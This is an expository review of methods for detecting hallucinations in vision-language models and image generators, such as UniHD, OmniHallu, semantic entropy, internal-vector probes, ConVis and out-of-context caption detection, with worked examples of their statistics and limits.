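GPT-4o tests each picture by answering the five questions about it, and an image model's score is the average share of correct answers. DALL-E 3 scored 0.66 in science and 0.67 in history. The four versions of Stable Diffusion scored between 0.31 and 0.58. These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the students chose the picture with the most obvious errors from the ten that each model generated for a prompt.

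The textbook figures scored only 0.86 and 0.87, although they should have scored close to 1. If one wrong answer is enough to reject a picture, I-HallA rejects almost half of these figures (48 per cent in science and 47 per cent in history). This is about what we would expect if each of five questions had an 86 per cent chance of being answered correctly, since only 47 per cent of pictures would then pass all five (0.86⁵ = 0.47). Lim and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in the questions and the limits of the model that answers them. The score can therefore be used to compare image models over many prompts, but it's a poor basis for deciding that a single picture contains an error.

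### UniHD: claims, tools and a verdict

The detector UniHD, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, checks captions as well as generated pictures and gets some of its evidence from outside tools. One of their examples is a photograph of two football players, with a caption that puts the player on the right in a red uniform and in the team Club América. UniHD handles it in four steps:

1. A VLM, either GPT-4V or Gemini, splits the caption into claims. For a generated picture, it splits the prompt instead.
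2. The VLM decides which tools each claim needs and writes a question for each tool, or "none".
3. The tools run at the same time. Grounding DINO, an object detector, draws boxes around the players and uniforms. MAERec, a program that reads text in pictures, finds "DALLAS" on the uniform. A Google search returns information about Club América. For attributes such as colour, UniHD has no separate tool and asks the VLM itself, which answers that the uniform is white.
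4. The VLM receives the picture, the claims and all the evidence, and labels each claim as hallucinated or not, with a reason. It rejects both claims about the player.

To test UniHD, Chen and colleagues made a benchmark, MHaluBench, from 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about pictures, and 220 generated pictures. It supplies the claims ready-made, so the results don't include mistakes from the first step. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting false claims and for recognising true ones. With two worked examples in its prompt but no tools, GPT-4V scored 79.1 on image-to-text and 80.7 on text-to-image. UniHD raised these scores to 81.6 and 85.8.

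The tools helped most where they added a skill that GPT-4V lacked. For generated pictures, they raised the F1 score by 15.7 points on false claims about text in the picture and by 14.6 on false claims about facts. They helped less with attributes such as colour, where the check consisted of asking the same model again. The gain there was 2.2 points for generated pictures and 0.3 in the image-to-text tests.

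A detector can reach the wrong verdict even when its evidence is correct. In one case, the claim was that a police car had "POLICIA MILITAR" written on the back, and the text reader correctly reported "POLICA MILITAR". GPT-4V noted the missing letter but accepted the claim, reasoning that the second word confirmed what the label was meant to be. VLMs made a similar mistake when they read "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL", but GPT-4V already had an accurate transcription.

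### OmniHallu: several judges instead of one

OmniHallu, from September 2026, follows a similar plan but has several models check most claims. It also covers video and audio. For images, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the caption or prompt into atomic claims. In a comparison with claims that people had written, it covered 96 per cent of them.
2. A newer version of Grounding DINO checks the claims about objects. GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B each check the claims about attributes, relations and events, and the majority wins.
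3. GPT-5.2 reads the votes, the evidence from each expert and how confident it was, then gives a final label with a reason.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on their own benchmark of 10,000 samples, half of them images and the rest video and audio. Six in ten samples are descriptions of existing media, and four in ten are media generated from a prompt. Four VLMs wrote the image captions, and DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney v6 generated the pictures. Of the hallucinations, 35 per cent concern objects, 25 per cent attributes, 25 per cent events and 15 per cent relations.

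Three annotators reviewed every sample, and the researchers discarded the 24.3 per cent on which the annotators disagreed. This makes the labels reliable but also removes many of the ambiguous cases a detector would meet in practice, so real performance is likely to be worse.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for the two image tasks. Self-Check means that GPT-4.1 checks the claims by reasoning, without any tools.

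| Detector | Final judge | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Check | GPT-4.1 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| UniHD | GPT-4.1 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-5.2 | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| OmniHallu without splitting into claims | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| OmniHallu without voting | GPT-5.2 | 77.6 | 76.6 |

OmniHallu's best scores are about four points above UniHD's, but it used a newer model, GPT-5.2, as its final judge. When both used GPT-4.1, OmniHallu scored slightly lower. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and point out that their system beat the alternatives on video and audio even with GPT-4.1. They give no result for UniHD with GPT-5.2, so there is no evidence that the extra judges make OmniHallu better than UniHD on images.

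Removing the step in which the system splits the text into claims lowered the scores by 7.5 to 8 points, because the final judge then had to assess the whole text at once. Removing the vote lowered them by a little over 5 points. Claims about objects were the easiest to check and claims about relations the hardest. In a sample of the system's mistakes on images, most involved small or partly hidden objects or slight differences in attributes.

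Running the whole system takes about 15 seconds and costs about 12 cents per sample. To reduce both, Yang and colleagues trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a verifier that labels a claim as supported or unsupported, or abstains. The system accepts a label if the verifier's confidence in it is above 0.85, and otherwise sends the claim to the experts. Only 34.2 per cent of samples then need the experts, which cuts the time to about 6 seconds and the cost to about 5 cents per sample.

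The loss in accuracy is hard to determine. The system with the verifier scored 80.5, but Yang and colleagues don't break this figure down by task. The full system averages 82.4 over the two image tasks and 77.5 over all six tasks, which include video and audio. The verifier therefore lowered the score by about two points if the 80.5 covers only the image tasks, but raised it by three if it covers all six.

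### Finding the wrong words

If a detector only judges whether a claim is correct, an editor still has to find and correct the mistake. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to mark the hallucinated words in a VLM's response, assign each marked passage to one of 12 types of error, and explain how to correct it.

The researchers began with a VLM's answers to questions about pictures. Gemini 3 Pro inserted errors into the correct answers and marked the existing errors in the wrong ones. After automatic quality checks, this produced nearly 30,000 training examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL models, first on these examples and then with rewards for marking the right words and naming the right type of error.

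One measure of success is how much the marked words overlap with the words that are really wrong:

overlap = words in both / words in either

If a caption places the cup "to the left of" the book and only "left" is wrong, a detector that marks all four words has an overlap of 1/4. The stricter of the two scores in *HalluScope* requires at least 1/2, so it would count this as a miss, even though a human editor would find the marking useful. The table gives F1 scores under this rule on MHALO, an existing benchmark with four parts.

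| | RLHF-V | M-HalDetect | Geo170K | MathV360K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 43.7 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 | 66.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 49.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 34.6 | 13.7 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 30.4 |

HalluScope scores nine points higher on average than Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general models, but much of the lead comes from geometry and other math problems (Geo170K and MathV360K). The two score almost the same on RLHF-V, which contains ordinary responses about images.

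Jin and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis helps a VLM correct itself. Over four rounds of feedback, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 68.8 to 81.2 per cent with the full explanations. It rose to 76.8 per cent when they told the model only that its response might be wrong, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on the diagnosis. On AMBER, a separate test of image descriptions, the vague feedback raised the share of Qwen's descriptions with a hallucination from 54.2 to 64.4 per cent, while the full explanations lowered it slightly, to 52.9 per cent. The explanations helped the older LLaVA-1.5-7B more, lowering its share from 33.3 to 20.5 per cent.

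*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work between two models. A detector lists the wrong words in a caption and their types, and an ordinary program puts tags around them. A reviewer model then looks at each tagged word in context, confirms or rejects the tag, and suggests a replacement. Having a program insert the tags avoids a common failure of earlier systems, in which the language model had to copy out the whole caption and could garble it.

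Wada and colleagues created training data by inserting linked errors into correct captions, because one error can lead to another. If a caption mentions apples that aren't in the picture, it may also describe their colour and the bowl they are in. The researchers recorded the links in a graph, so that removing an invented object also removed the errors that depended on it. Davidsonian Scene Graph uses the same kind of dependency to determine which questions make sense.

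211 annotators marked errors in about 6,900 captions from 12 models, and 400 of these captions formed the test set. ZINA's F1 score for finding and classifying the wrong words was 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o, so even the better system is far from reliable. The task is also easier than checking a new caption, because ZINA receives a detailed, human-written description of the picture. The supplement to *ZINA* reports that GPT-4o scored 27.0 with that description and no picture, so most of its score came from comparing two texts. ZINA is therefore better suited to preparing training data than to checking captions that have no human description to compare against.

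The same tests show that a score for the whole image-text pair barely reflects small errors. The systems' F1 scores for finding the errors ranged from 0.8 to 45.2, but a CLIP-based score for their corrected captions ranged only from 64.0 to 66.1. The captions average 174 words, so most of the text stays the same whether or not a system corrects the wrong word. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens at a time, so researchers must score long captions one sentence at a time and average the results.

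### How many flags are right?

A detector's score on a benchmark can give a misleading idea of how it would perform in use, because benchmarks contain far more errors than most real captions do. On image-to-text, OmniHallu caught 81 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the true ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of the claims in some collection of captions are false. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false and 950 are true. The detector flags 40.5 of the false claims and 161.5 of the true ones, so the share of flags that are right is

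40.5 / (40.5 + 161.5) = 0.20

or one in five. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last row is close to the overall hallucination rate in OmniHallu's benchmark.

| Claims that are false | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 54% | 94.6% |
| 43% | 78% | 85.3% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since OmniHallu's published results don't fully agree with one another. Its accuracy and the shares of true and false claims it labelled correctly imply that about 10 per cent of the claims were false, but the share of its flags that were right implies about 54 per cent, so these results can't all describe the same set of claims. UniHD's results on MHaluBench are consistent and lead to a similar conclusion. With GPT-4V, it caught 85 per cent of false claims and flagged 22 per cent of true ones, so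 if 5 per cent of claims were false, about one flag in six would be right.

False alarms also add up over a caption. If a caption makes four claims and all are true, the chance that a detector flags at least one is

1 − 0.83⁴ = 0.53

assuming that its mistakes are independent. A system that rejected every caption with a flagged claim would throw out more than half of the perfect ones. I-HallA's rejection of nearly half the textbook figures has the same cause.

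The detector can still help people choose which claims to check. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a person who checked only the flagged claims would read 202 of every 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 errors. About 1 per cent of the unread claims would still be false. Automatic deletion or correction needs a much lower rate of false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 4 per cent of true claims while still catching 81 per cent of the false ones.

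### When the judge shares the generator's expectations

All these calculations assume that the detector's errors are independent of the errors of the model it checks. But a judge model has often been trained on similar data, so it can be least reliable on the claims that most need checking. For example, if a VLM describes the dog with five legs as having four, a judge with the same bias toward four legs may make the same mistake and approve the caption.

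Several of the systems in this section may miss errors that the models they rely on also miss. In OmniHallu's benchmark, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B wrote captions and then served as expert judges. HalluScope learned from errors that Gemini 3 Pro had inserted or marked, so its training examples can't include an existing error that Gemini overlooked. OmniHallu's small verifier was trained with rewards for matching the human labels and for agreeing with the experts. Removing the reward for agreement lowered its score by 7.4 points, while removing the reward for correct labels lowered it by 4.7. The verifier evidently learned a great deal from imitating the experts, so it could also have learned any mistakes they share.

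I-HallA relies on GPT-4o to write the questions and to answer them. When Lim and colleagues first asked GPT-4o whether pictures were factual or hallucinated, it was much better at accepting correct pictures than at rejecting wrong ones. In five attempts per picture, it gave the right answer at most once for 36 of the 100 wrong history pictures, compared with 4 of the 100 correct ones. The wrong pictures came from DALL-E 3, another OpenAI model, but there was no comparison with pictures from another company's model, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o is biased towards images from OpenAI models. GPT-4o may simply lack the historical knowledge needed to identify the errors.

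Voting among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 20 per cent of claims. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together on

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10 per cent of claims. If they are always wrong about the same claims, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the extra judges are useless. In between, suppose that a shared expectation misleads all three on 10 per cent of claims and that they err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and no number of similar judges could bring the figure below 10.

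OmniHallu's results look like the case in between. Its image-to-text score rose from 77.6 with one expert to 80.5 with two and 83.0 with three. If the score roughly measures accuracy, three independent judges should have reached about 87. The comparison is loose, because an object detector checks some of the claims and GPT-5.2 can overrule the vote. But Yang and colleagues warn that a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the experts make.

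### Do human ratings and mixed judges settle the matter?

High agreement with people is some evidence that a detector works, but how much depends on the pictures they rated. For I-HallA, Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 participants. The participants rated only ten pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. Four of the pictures were textbook figures and six came from image models, and such clear differences in quality make a high correlation easier to achieve. The participants also answered GPT-4o's questions, so the result shows that GPT-4o can answer those questions much as people do, but not that the questions cover the errors that matter.

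Larger checks give more mixed results. In IGenBench, Gemini's agreement with people varied by type of detail, so an overall average would hide its weakness at judging how charts represent numbers. A detector's agreement with people can also fall as image models improve, as it did with GenEval's program.

There is little evidence for the obvious precaution of using a judge from a different company than the generator. IGenBench found no sign that Gemini favoured Google's image model. OmniHallu's three experts come from different developers, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare them with three models from the same developer, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from having more judges.

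Using a model from another company may not be enough. The models in VLMBias came from more than one company, and they still mostly gave the expected answer. Different companies probably trained their models on much the same web pages, which will have shown far more dogs with four legs than with five. If three such models agree on a caption, their agreement may reflect their shared training data more than the picture.

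UniHD's results suggest that adding a different kind of tool may help more than adding another VLM. Its largest gains came from a text reader and a web search, which supply information differently from the judge, and its smallest came from querying the judge again. For the five-legged dog, a similar tool would locate and count legs without first identifying the animal. However, a language model still gives the final verdict in both UniHD and OmniHallu, and it may dismiss a fifth leg as easily as a missing letter on a police car.

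## Can a model's own behaviour reveal that it is hallucinating?

The detectors in the last section use other models or tools to compare a text with an image. Researchers also look for signs of hallucination in the model that wrote the text. They check whether its repeated answers agree, whether its answer changes when they remove the image, what its internal vectors contain, and how it responds to a new picture generated from its own caption.

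### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that invents a detail may invent a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure for text-only language models. They look for "confabulations", wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, when they asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method has three steps:

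1. Ask the same question ten times, with random sampling instead of greedy decoding.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, which a language model decides.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to the input x has the meaning c. In the simplest version, it is the share of the ten answers with that meaning.

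Suppose someone asks a VLM what a man on a beach is carrying. Seven answers mean a bag, two a book and one a handbag. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. It depends only on how the answers are divided among meanings, so the same answers would still give 0.80 if the man were carrying a book. Semantic entropy can mark a question as risky, but it doesn't identify the right answer.

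The entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Handbag" implies "bag" but not the other way round, so the two count as different meanings. Merging them would lower the entropy to 0.50. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar false alarm, in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached only 0.69.

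### Adding noise to the image

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, adapted the method to VLMs. They add a little random noise to the image, keep the question the same, and collect ten answers from ten noisy copies. They then choose a typical answer p for each group and calculate

u = Σ_{k≠k′} w_k w_k′ d(p_k, p_k′)

where w is a group's share of the answers and d is the difference in meaning between two typical answers. If all three answers about the man on the beach were a distance of 1 apart, u would be 0.46. If "bag" and "handbag" were only 0.1 apart, it would fall to 0.33, so near-synonyms do less harm than in semantic entropy.

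The table gives AUROC on AOKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that also require general knowledge.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy images | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Huy and colleagues argue that the noise reveals ambiguity in the relevant objects, but their check only partly supports this. When they added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answer, the AUROC was 0.791. When they added it everywhere else, the AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.711 for the same method without noise. About half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on disturbing the relevant objects, so the method may partly measure how unstable the model is in general.

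They leave the question unchanged because rewording it tends to change the answers more than the noise does, so the result would measure sensitivity to wording. Still, one method that rewords the question beat semantic entropy on Qwen2.5-VL (0.731 against 0.702), though it did worse on Qwen3-VL (0.720 against 0.746).

A check that takes less compute compares a caption with the model's own short answers. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a caption mentions a potted plant, but the same model answers "no" when asked if there is one. The paper reports that such answers are a reliable sign of hallucination. But some models may rarely answer "no", and the POPE results for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA suggest that this check would miss many of their errors.

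### CrossCheckGPT: asking other models

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCheckGPT*, assume that independent models seldom invent the same detail. In the explicit version of their method, several other models describe the image, and a language model judges whether each description supports each sentence of the caption. In the implicit version, the other models look for errors in the sentence directly. Its score is

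C = Σ_j η_j y_j

where y_j is 1 if model *j* finds an error and 0 if it doesn't. The weights η_j add up to 1 and favour models that seldom contradict themselves:

η_j = e^(−S_j/T) / Σ_k e^(−S_k/T)

S_j is the rate at which model *j* contradicts itself over repeated answers, and T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 0.1, three models with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most consistent model can therefore outvote the other two, even if it is consistently wrong.

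On image descriptions, the implicit version of CrossCheckGPT ranked models by how much they hallucinate almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 98.33 per cent. UniHD reached 33 per cent, and checking each model only against itself gave −10 per cent. The ranking covered just nine models, and two neighbours swapping places is enough to produce the 98.33 figure, so a few different judgements could change it considerably. For single images, the correlation with people was only 53 per cent, so CrossCheckGPT is more useful for choosing a model than for checking a caption.

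The models also have to be independent. In a test on written biographies, Sun and colleagues compared Vicuna, which is based on Llama 2, with Mistral. Models based on Llama 2 found fewer hallucinations in Vicuna's text, and models based on Mistral found fewer in Mistral's. Using both families gave Vicuna and Mistral almost equal scores.

### Taking the image away

Another test is to ask the question again without the image. If the answer hardly changes, the model may not have used the image. The MIRAGE study applied this comparison to whole benchmarks, but it also works on single answers, where it needs only one extra run.

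A correct answer can survive the removal for several reasons. The question may give it away. *Mirage Probes* measures this with a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question without its image, and Q∅ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". For the small VLM Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the logarithms are natural, the question text alone made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD's radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely.

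A model that used an image may still guess the same answer when the image is removed. Suppose a model uses the image for 80 of 100 questions with four options each, and answers the other 20 from the text. If it guesses at random on the 80 once the images are removed, about 20 of those answers will stay the same. The 20 answers based on text will too, so the model had used the image for about half of the 40 unchanged answers. An unchanged answer is therefore better evidence that the image wasn't needed than that the model ignored it.

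A changed answer isn't proof that the model used the image either, because the model may simply have invented something different the second time.

*VIHD* (2026), a detector for medical questions, collects one set of answers with all the image tokens and another with only some of them masked. It groups both sets by meaning and calculates the entropy of the combined result. Masking tends to affect answers to detailed questions more than answers to general ones, such as what type of scan the image is, so *VIHD* combines the two sets differently depending on how similar they are.

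### Reading the model's internal vectors

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a VLM's internal vectors show that an answer doesn't depend on the image, even when the image is present. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers built labels by running each question with and without its image:

- **Mirage-like:** both runs give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
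- **Not mirage-like:** without the image, the model says that it is uncertain or can't answer.
- **Ambiguous:** without the image, the model confidently gives a different answer or explanation. The researchers left these cases out.

They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. If some versions produced a mirage-like response and others didn't, they paired one response of each kind. Both responses concern the same image and almost the same question, so a classifier can't separate them by topic.

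The researchers then trained linear probes, like the one used to count legs for VLMBias, on the internal vectors for these pairs. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a classifier given only the words of the response. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, words only | Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | Qwen3-VL-32B, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
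| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The vectors contain some information that the words don't, most clearly on VQA-RAD. The signal is weak elsewhere, and the results for Ovis on MedXpertQA are based on only 18 training samples.

A different probe, which uses the difference between the vectors with and without the image, did much better on VQA-RAD, reaching 97 per cent for Ovis and 96 per cent for Qwen. These scores are less impressive than they look because the labels also depend on what the model does without the image. The probe may only be detecting that the model declined to answer, which is already visible in the text.

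The evidence on transfer is thin. The researchers trained Qwen probes on questions that seem to need the image and tested them on questions that don't, and the reverse. Accuracy was between 58 and 61 per cent in every combination, so the probes did about as well on the other kind of question as on the kind they were trained on. Only the classifier that reads words was tested across benchmarks, and its performance mostly fell to around chance. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar probe for text-only models did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

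The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text, and in the other, it forms a false internal picture. In VQA-RAD, 98 per cent of the mirage-like cases involved questions that GPT-5-mini judged impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58 per cent in MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent in MedXpertQA. Most mirages in VQA-RAD might therefore be of the second kind, which could make them easier to detect. But probes trained only on questions that need the image did no better, and the researchers present the idea as a hypothesis.

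### Detectors based on attention

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel. *Mirage Probes* got its best simple result for Qwen on VQA-RAD, 81 per cent, from this part of the model. However, the researchers chose whichever head or attention output scored highest on the test questions, so the figure is too high.

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the outputs of these heads. The detector compresses the outputs in a way that is meant to keep only what helps predict hallucination. The method also uses the detector to find heads that strongly influence hallucinations, and adjusts them while the model writes.

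*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* combines attention with masking. Its detector calculates how likely an object is to be hallucinated from shifts in the attention between text and image and changes in the answer's probability. One older competing method relies on how much attention goes to the image. That method could wrongly flag correct words late in a long answer, where attention to the image tends to fall whether or not the words are correct.

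### Drawing the caption

If a caption is right, a picture drawn from it should resemble the original. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ConVis*, use this idea to reduce hallucinations while a VLM writes:

1. The VLM writes four different captions of the original image.
2. Hyper-SDXL, a fast text-to-image model, draws a picture from each caption.
3. The VLM starts a new answer. For every token, it calculates scores with the original image and with each of the four drawings.
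4. The system lowers the scores of words that the drawings favour more than the original does.

The correction is the same as in visual contrastive decoding, except that the average score over the four drawings replaces the score for the noisy copy. For captions, Park and colleagues set α to 1, which squares the odds from the original image and divides them by the odds from the drawings. Suppose the man on the beach has a bag, but the VLM's odds for "book" over "bag" are 1.5 to 1. If the drawings clearly show a book, the odds from them might be 9 to 1. The new odds are 1.5²/9 = 0.25, so "bag" becomes the more likely word.

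The image generator's own mistakes can reverse this. If it leaves out the book and the drawings give even odds, the result is 1.5²/1 = 2.25, so the correction makes the hallucination *more* likely. Good drawings can also lower the odds of a correct word. If the VLM favours "bag" by 2 to 1 when it sees the small bag in the original, but by 9 to 1 when it sees a larger one in the drawings, the corrected odds fall to 2²/9 = 0.44. Using four drawings reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them, but not of mistakes that the generator makes every time. It often gets positions wrong, for instance, so a caption that puts the cup on the wrong side of the book could by chance produce a picture that matches the original.

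The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step instead of one.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.4 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| Beam search | 19.5 | 18.3 | 31.1 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 23.7 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| ConVis | 18.4 | 17.6 | 23.5 |

ConVis clearly helped MiniGPT-4. On the other two models, it was only about one point better than beam search, which needs no image generator. Its result for mPLUG-Owl2 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three sets of photographs.

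The gains on POPE's yes/no questions were also small. One question was whether a photograph of a fruit stand contained a bed. The captions didn't mention a bed, so the drawings were irrelevant to it.

A better image generator generally helped. In a separate test, replacing the weakest of three generators with the strongest lowered LLaVA's rate from 20.2 to 17.0 per cent. Park and colleagues ranked the generators by CLIPScore, which largely ignores how objects relate to each other, so the result doesn't show that the strongest generator can redraw a relation correctly.

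The comparison ConVis makes could serve as a hallucination detector, although ConVis itself isn't one. In a single example, a VLM described a dog leaping over a pool as jumping over a car in a parking lot. Its predictions with the original image and with the drawing made from its description differed most at the word "car". Park and colleagues did not measure how often the largest difference falls on a hallucinated word.

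### When the model is consistently wrong

All of these signals work poorly when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a VLM gives "four" a probability of 0.98 when it counts the legs of a five-legged dog. The chance that ten answers are all "four" is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, and in that case the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method isn't designed for consistent errors.

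Huy and colleagues tested this weakness on VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture may contradict. Among the questions Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, they compared cases where its internal image vectors indicated confidence with cases where they did not. Ordinary semantic entropy was high only in the uncertain cases, so it missed the confident errors.

Adding noise to the image raised the entropy of the confident errors, but only by 0.16 on average. For comparison, the entropy is 0.33 when one answer out of ten differs from the rest. On VILP as a whole, the full method raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.535, close to guessing, to 0.650. It barely changed Gemma3's (0.660 to 0.665).

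Removing the image can't separate the wrong answer about the five-legged dog from the right answer about an ordinary dog. The test flags the five-legged dog because the model is likely to say "four" with or without the image, but it would flag an ordinary dog for the same reason. Generating an image from the caption and comparing it with the original doesn't help either, because the image generator would probably draw four legs, and a VLM that overlooks the fifth leg in the original would find no difference.

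The problem may grow as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of text-only models, finds that inconsistent errors become much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors stay as common or become more common. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain, and all four types of detector in the study struggled to catch them.

The study addresses this with a probe that also uses a second model's internal vectors, since different models often make different consistent errors. This improved detection in three families of language models. It may help less where models share expectations, as they did on VLMBias.

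### What can outsiders measure?

Most users of commercial VLMs can see only the finished text. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, with or without noisy images | Text output | About ten more answers, then grouping them |
| CrossCheckGPT, implicit version | Text output from several models | Each model checks each sentence |
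| Image removal | Text output | One more answer |
| Probes and attention-based detectors | Internal vectors or attention weights | Little per answer, but training needs labelled examples |
| ConVis | Scores for every possible next token | Four captions, four drawings and five calculations per token |

Someone without access to a model's internals can still measure how much its answers disagree and how they change when the image is removed. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a model's output text can be enough to detect false claims, at least in tasks without images. Without access to GPT-4's token probabilities, they split its biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions about each claim, and counted how often GPT-4's new answers agreed. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was true.

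Developers and anyone using an open-weight model can also read the model's internal vectors, which may provide the same signal with less computation. *HEDGE* (2025) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy directly from these vectors.

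## How are real images with false captions detected?

An out-of-context pair is a real image with a caption that misstates what the image shows, or where or when it was taken. The detectors described so far look for a disagreement between image and text, but an out-of-context pair may not contain one. Making such a pair also takes no technical skill. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), out-of-context images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

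### A flood in the wrong year

Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, illustrates the problem with a real aerial image of a flood and a deliberately false caption: "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A." The caption makes three claims:

1. The image shows a flood.
2. The flood was in City A.
3. It happened in 2025.

Anyone can see from the image that the first claim is true, but nothing in it confirms or refutes the other two. CLIP would probably give the pair a high similarity score, because both the image and the text are about a flood. A detector that checks each claim separately would confirm the flood, but a VLM could only guess the year, because a flood seen from the air looks much the same in 2018 as in 2025.

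Some photographs contain clues to their date or place, such as a shop sign or a model of car. This one can be identified only from its source record, which shows that the Geospatial Information Authority of Japan took it in Mabi, Kurashiki, on 9 July 2018. Even an accurate news report about a flood in City A would not have helped, because it wouldn't connect this image to that flood.

### Comparing the image with its caption

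Early researchers lacked large collections of false image-caption pairs, so they made their own. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built *NewsCLIPpings* from captioned photographs published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. They kept each caption and replaced its photograph with one from a different story.

Random replacements were too easy to detect. Given a caption, the true photograph and four random ones, CLIP picked the true one 97 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore searched for convincing replacements in four ways:

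- a photograph that CLIP considers similar to the caption
- a photograph whose own caption resembles the given one
- a photograph of the same person in a different context
- a photograph of the same type of scene at a different event

The search for similar scenes matched a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The caption and photograph had to come from stories at least 30 days apart. The researchers also filtered the pairs so that CLIP, given a caption with its true and false photographs, would choose the true one exactly half the time. The full set has 988,283 pairs, but most later work uses a balanced subset of 85,360.

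A CLIP model trained on the subset labelled 60 per cent of its test pairs correctly, and one trained on all the data reached 66 per cent. People also averaged 66 per cent in a test with 200 pairs, recognising 96 per cent of the true pairs but only 35 per cent of the false ones. The wording of the question, "Could this image belong to the given caption?", probably contributed to the low score on false pairs, because a photograph of earthquake damage in Chile, for example, could plausibly belong to a caption about an earthquake in Japan.

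Five people judged each pair, and all five missed 31 of the 100 false ones. Luo and colleagues estimate that people could have caught about two-thirds of these if they had known more, such as who was in the photograph. That leaves about ten pairs that perhaps no one could identify as false from the image and caption alone.

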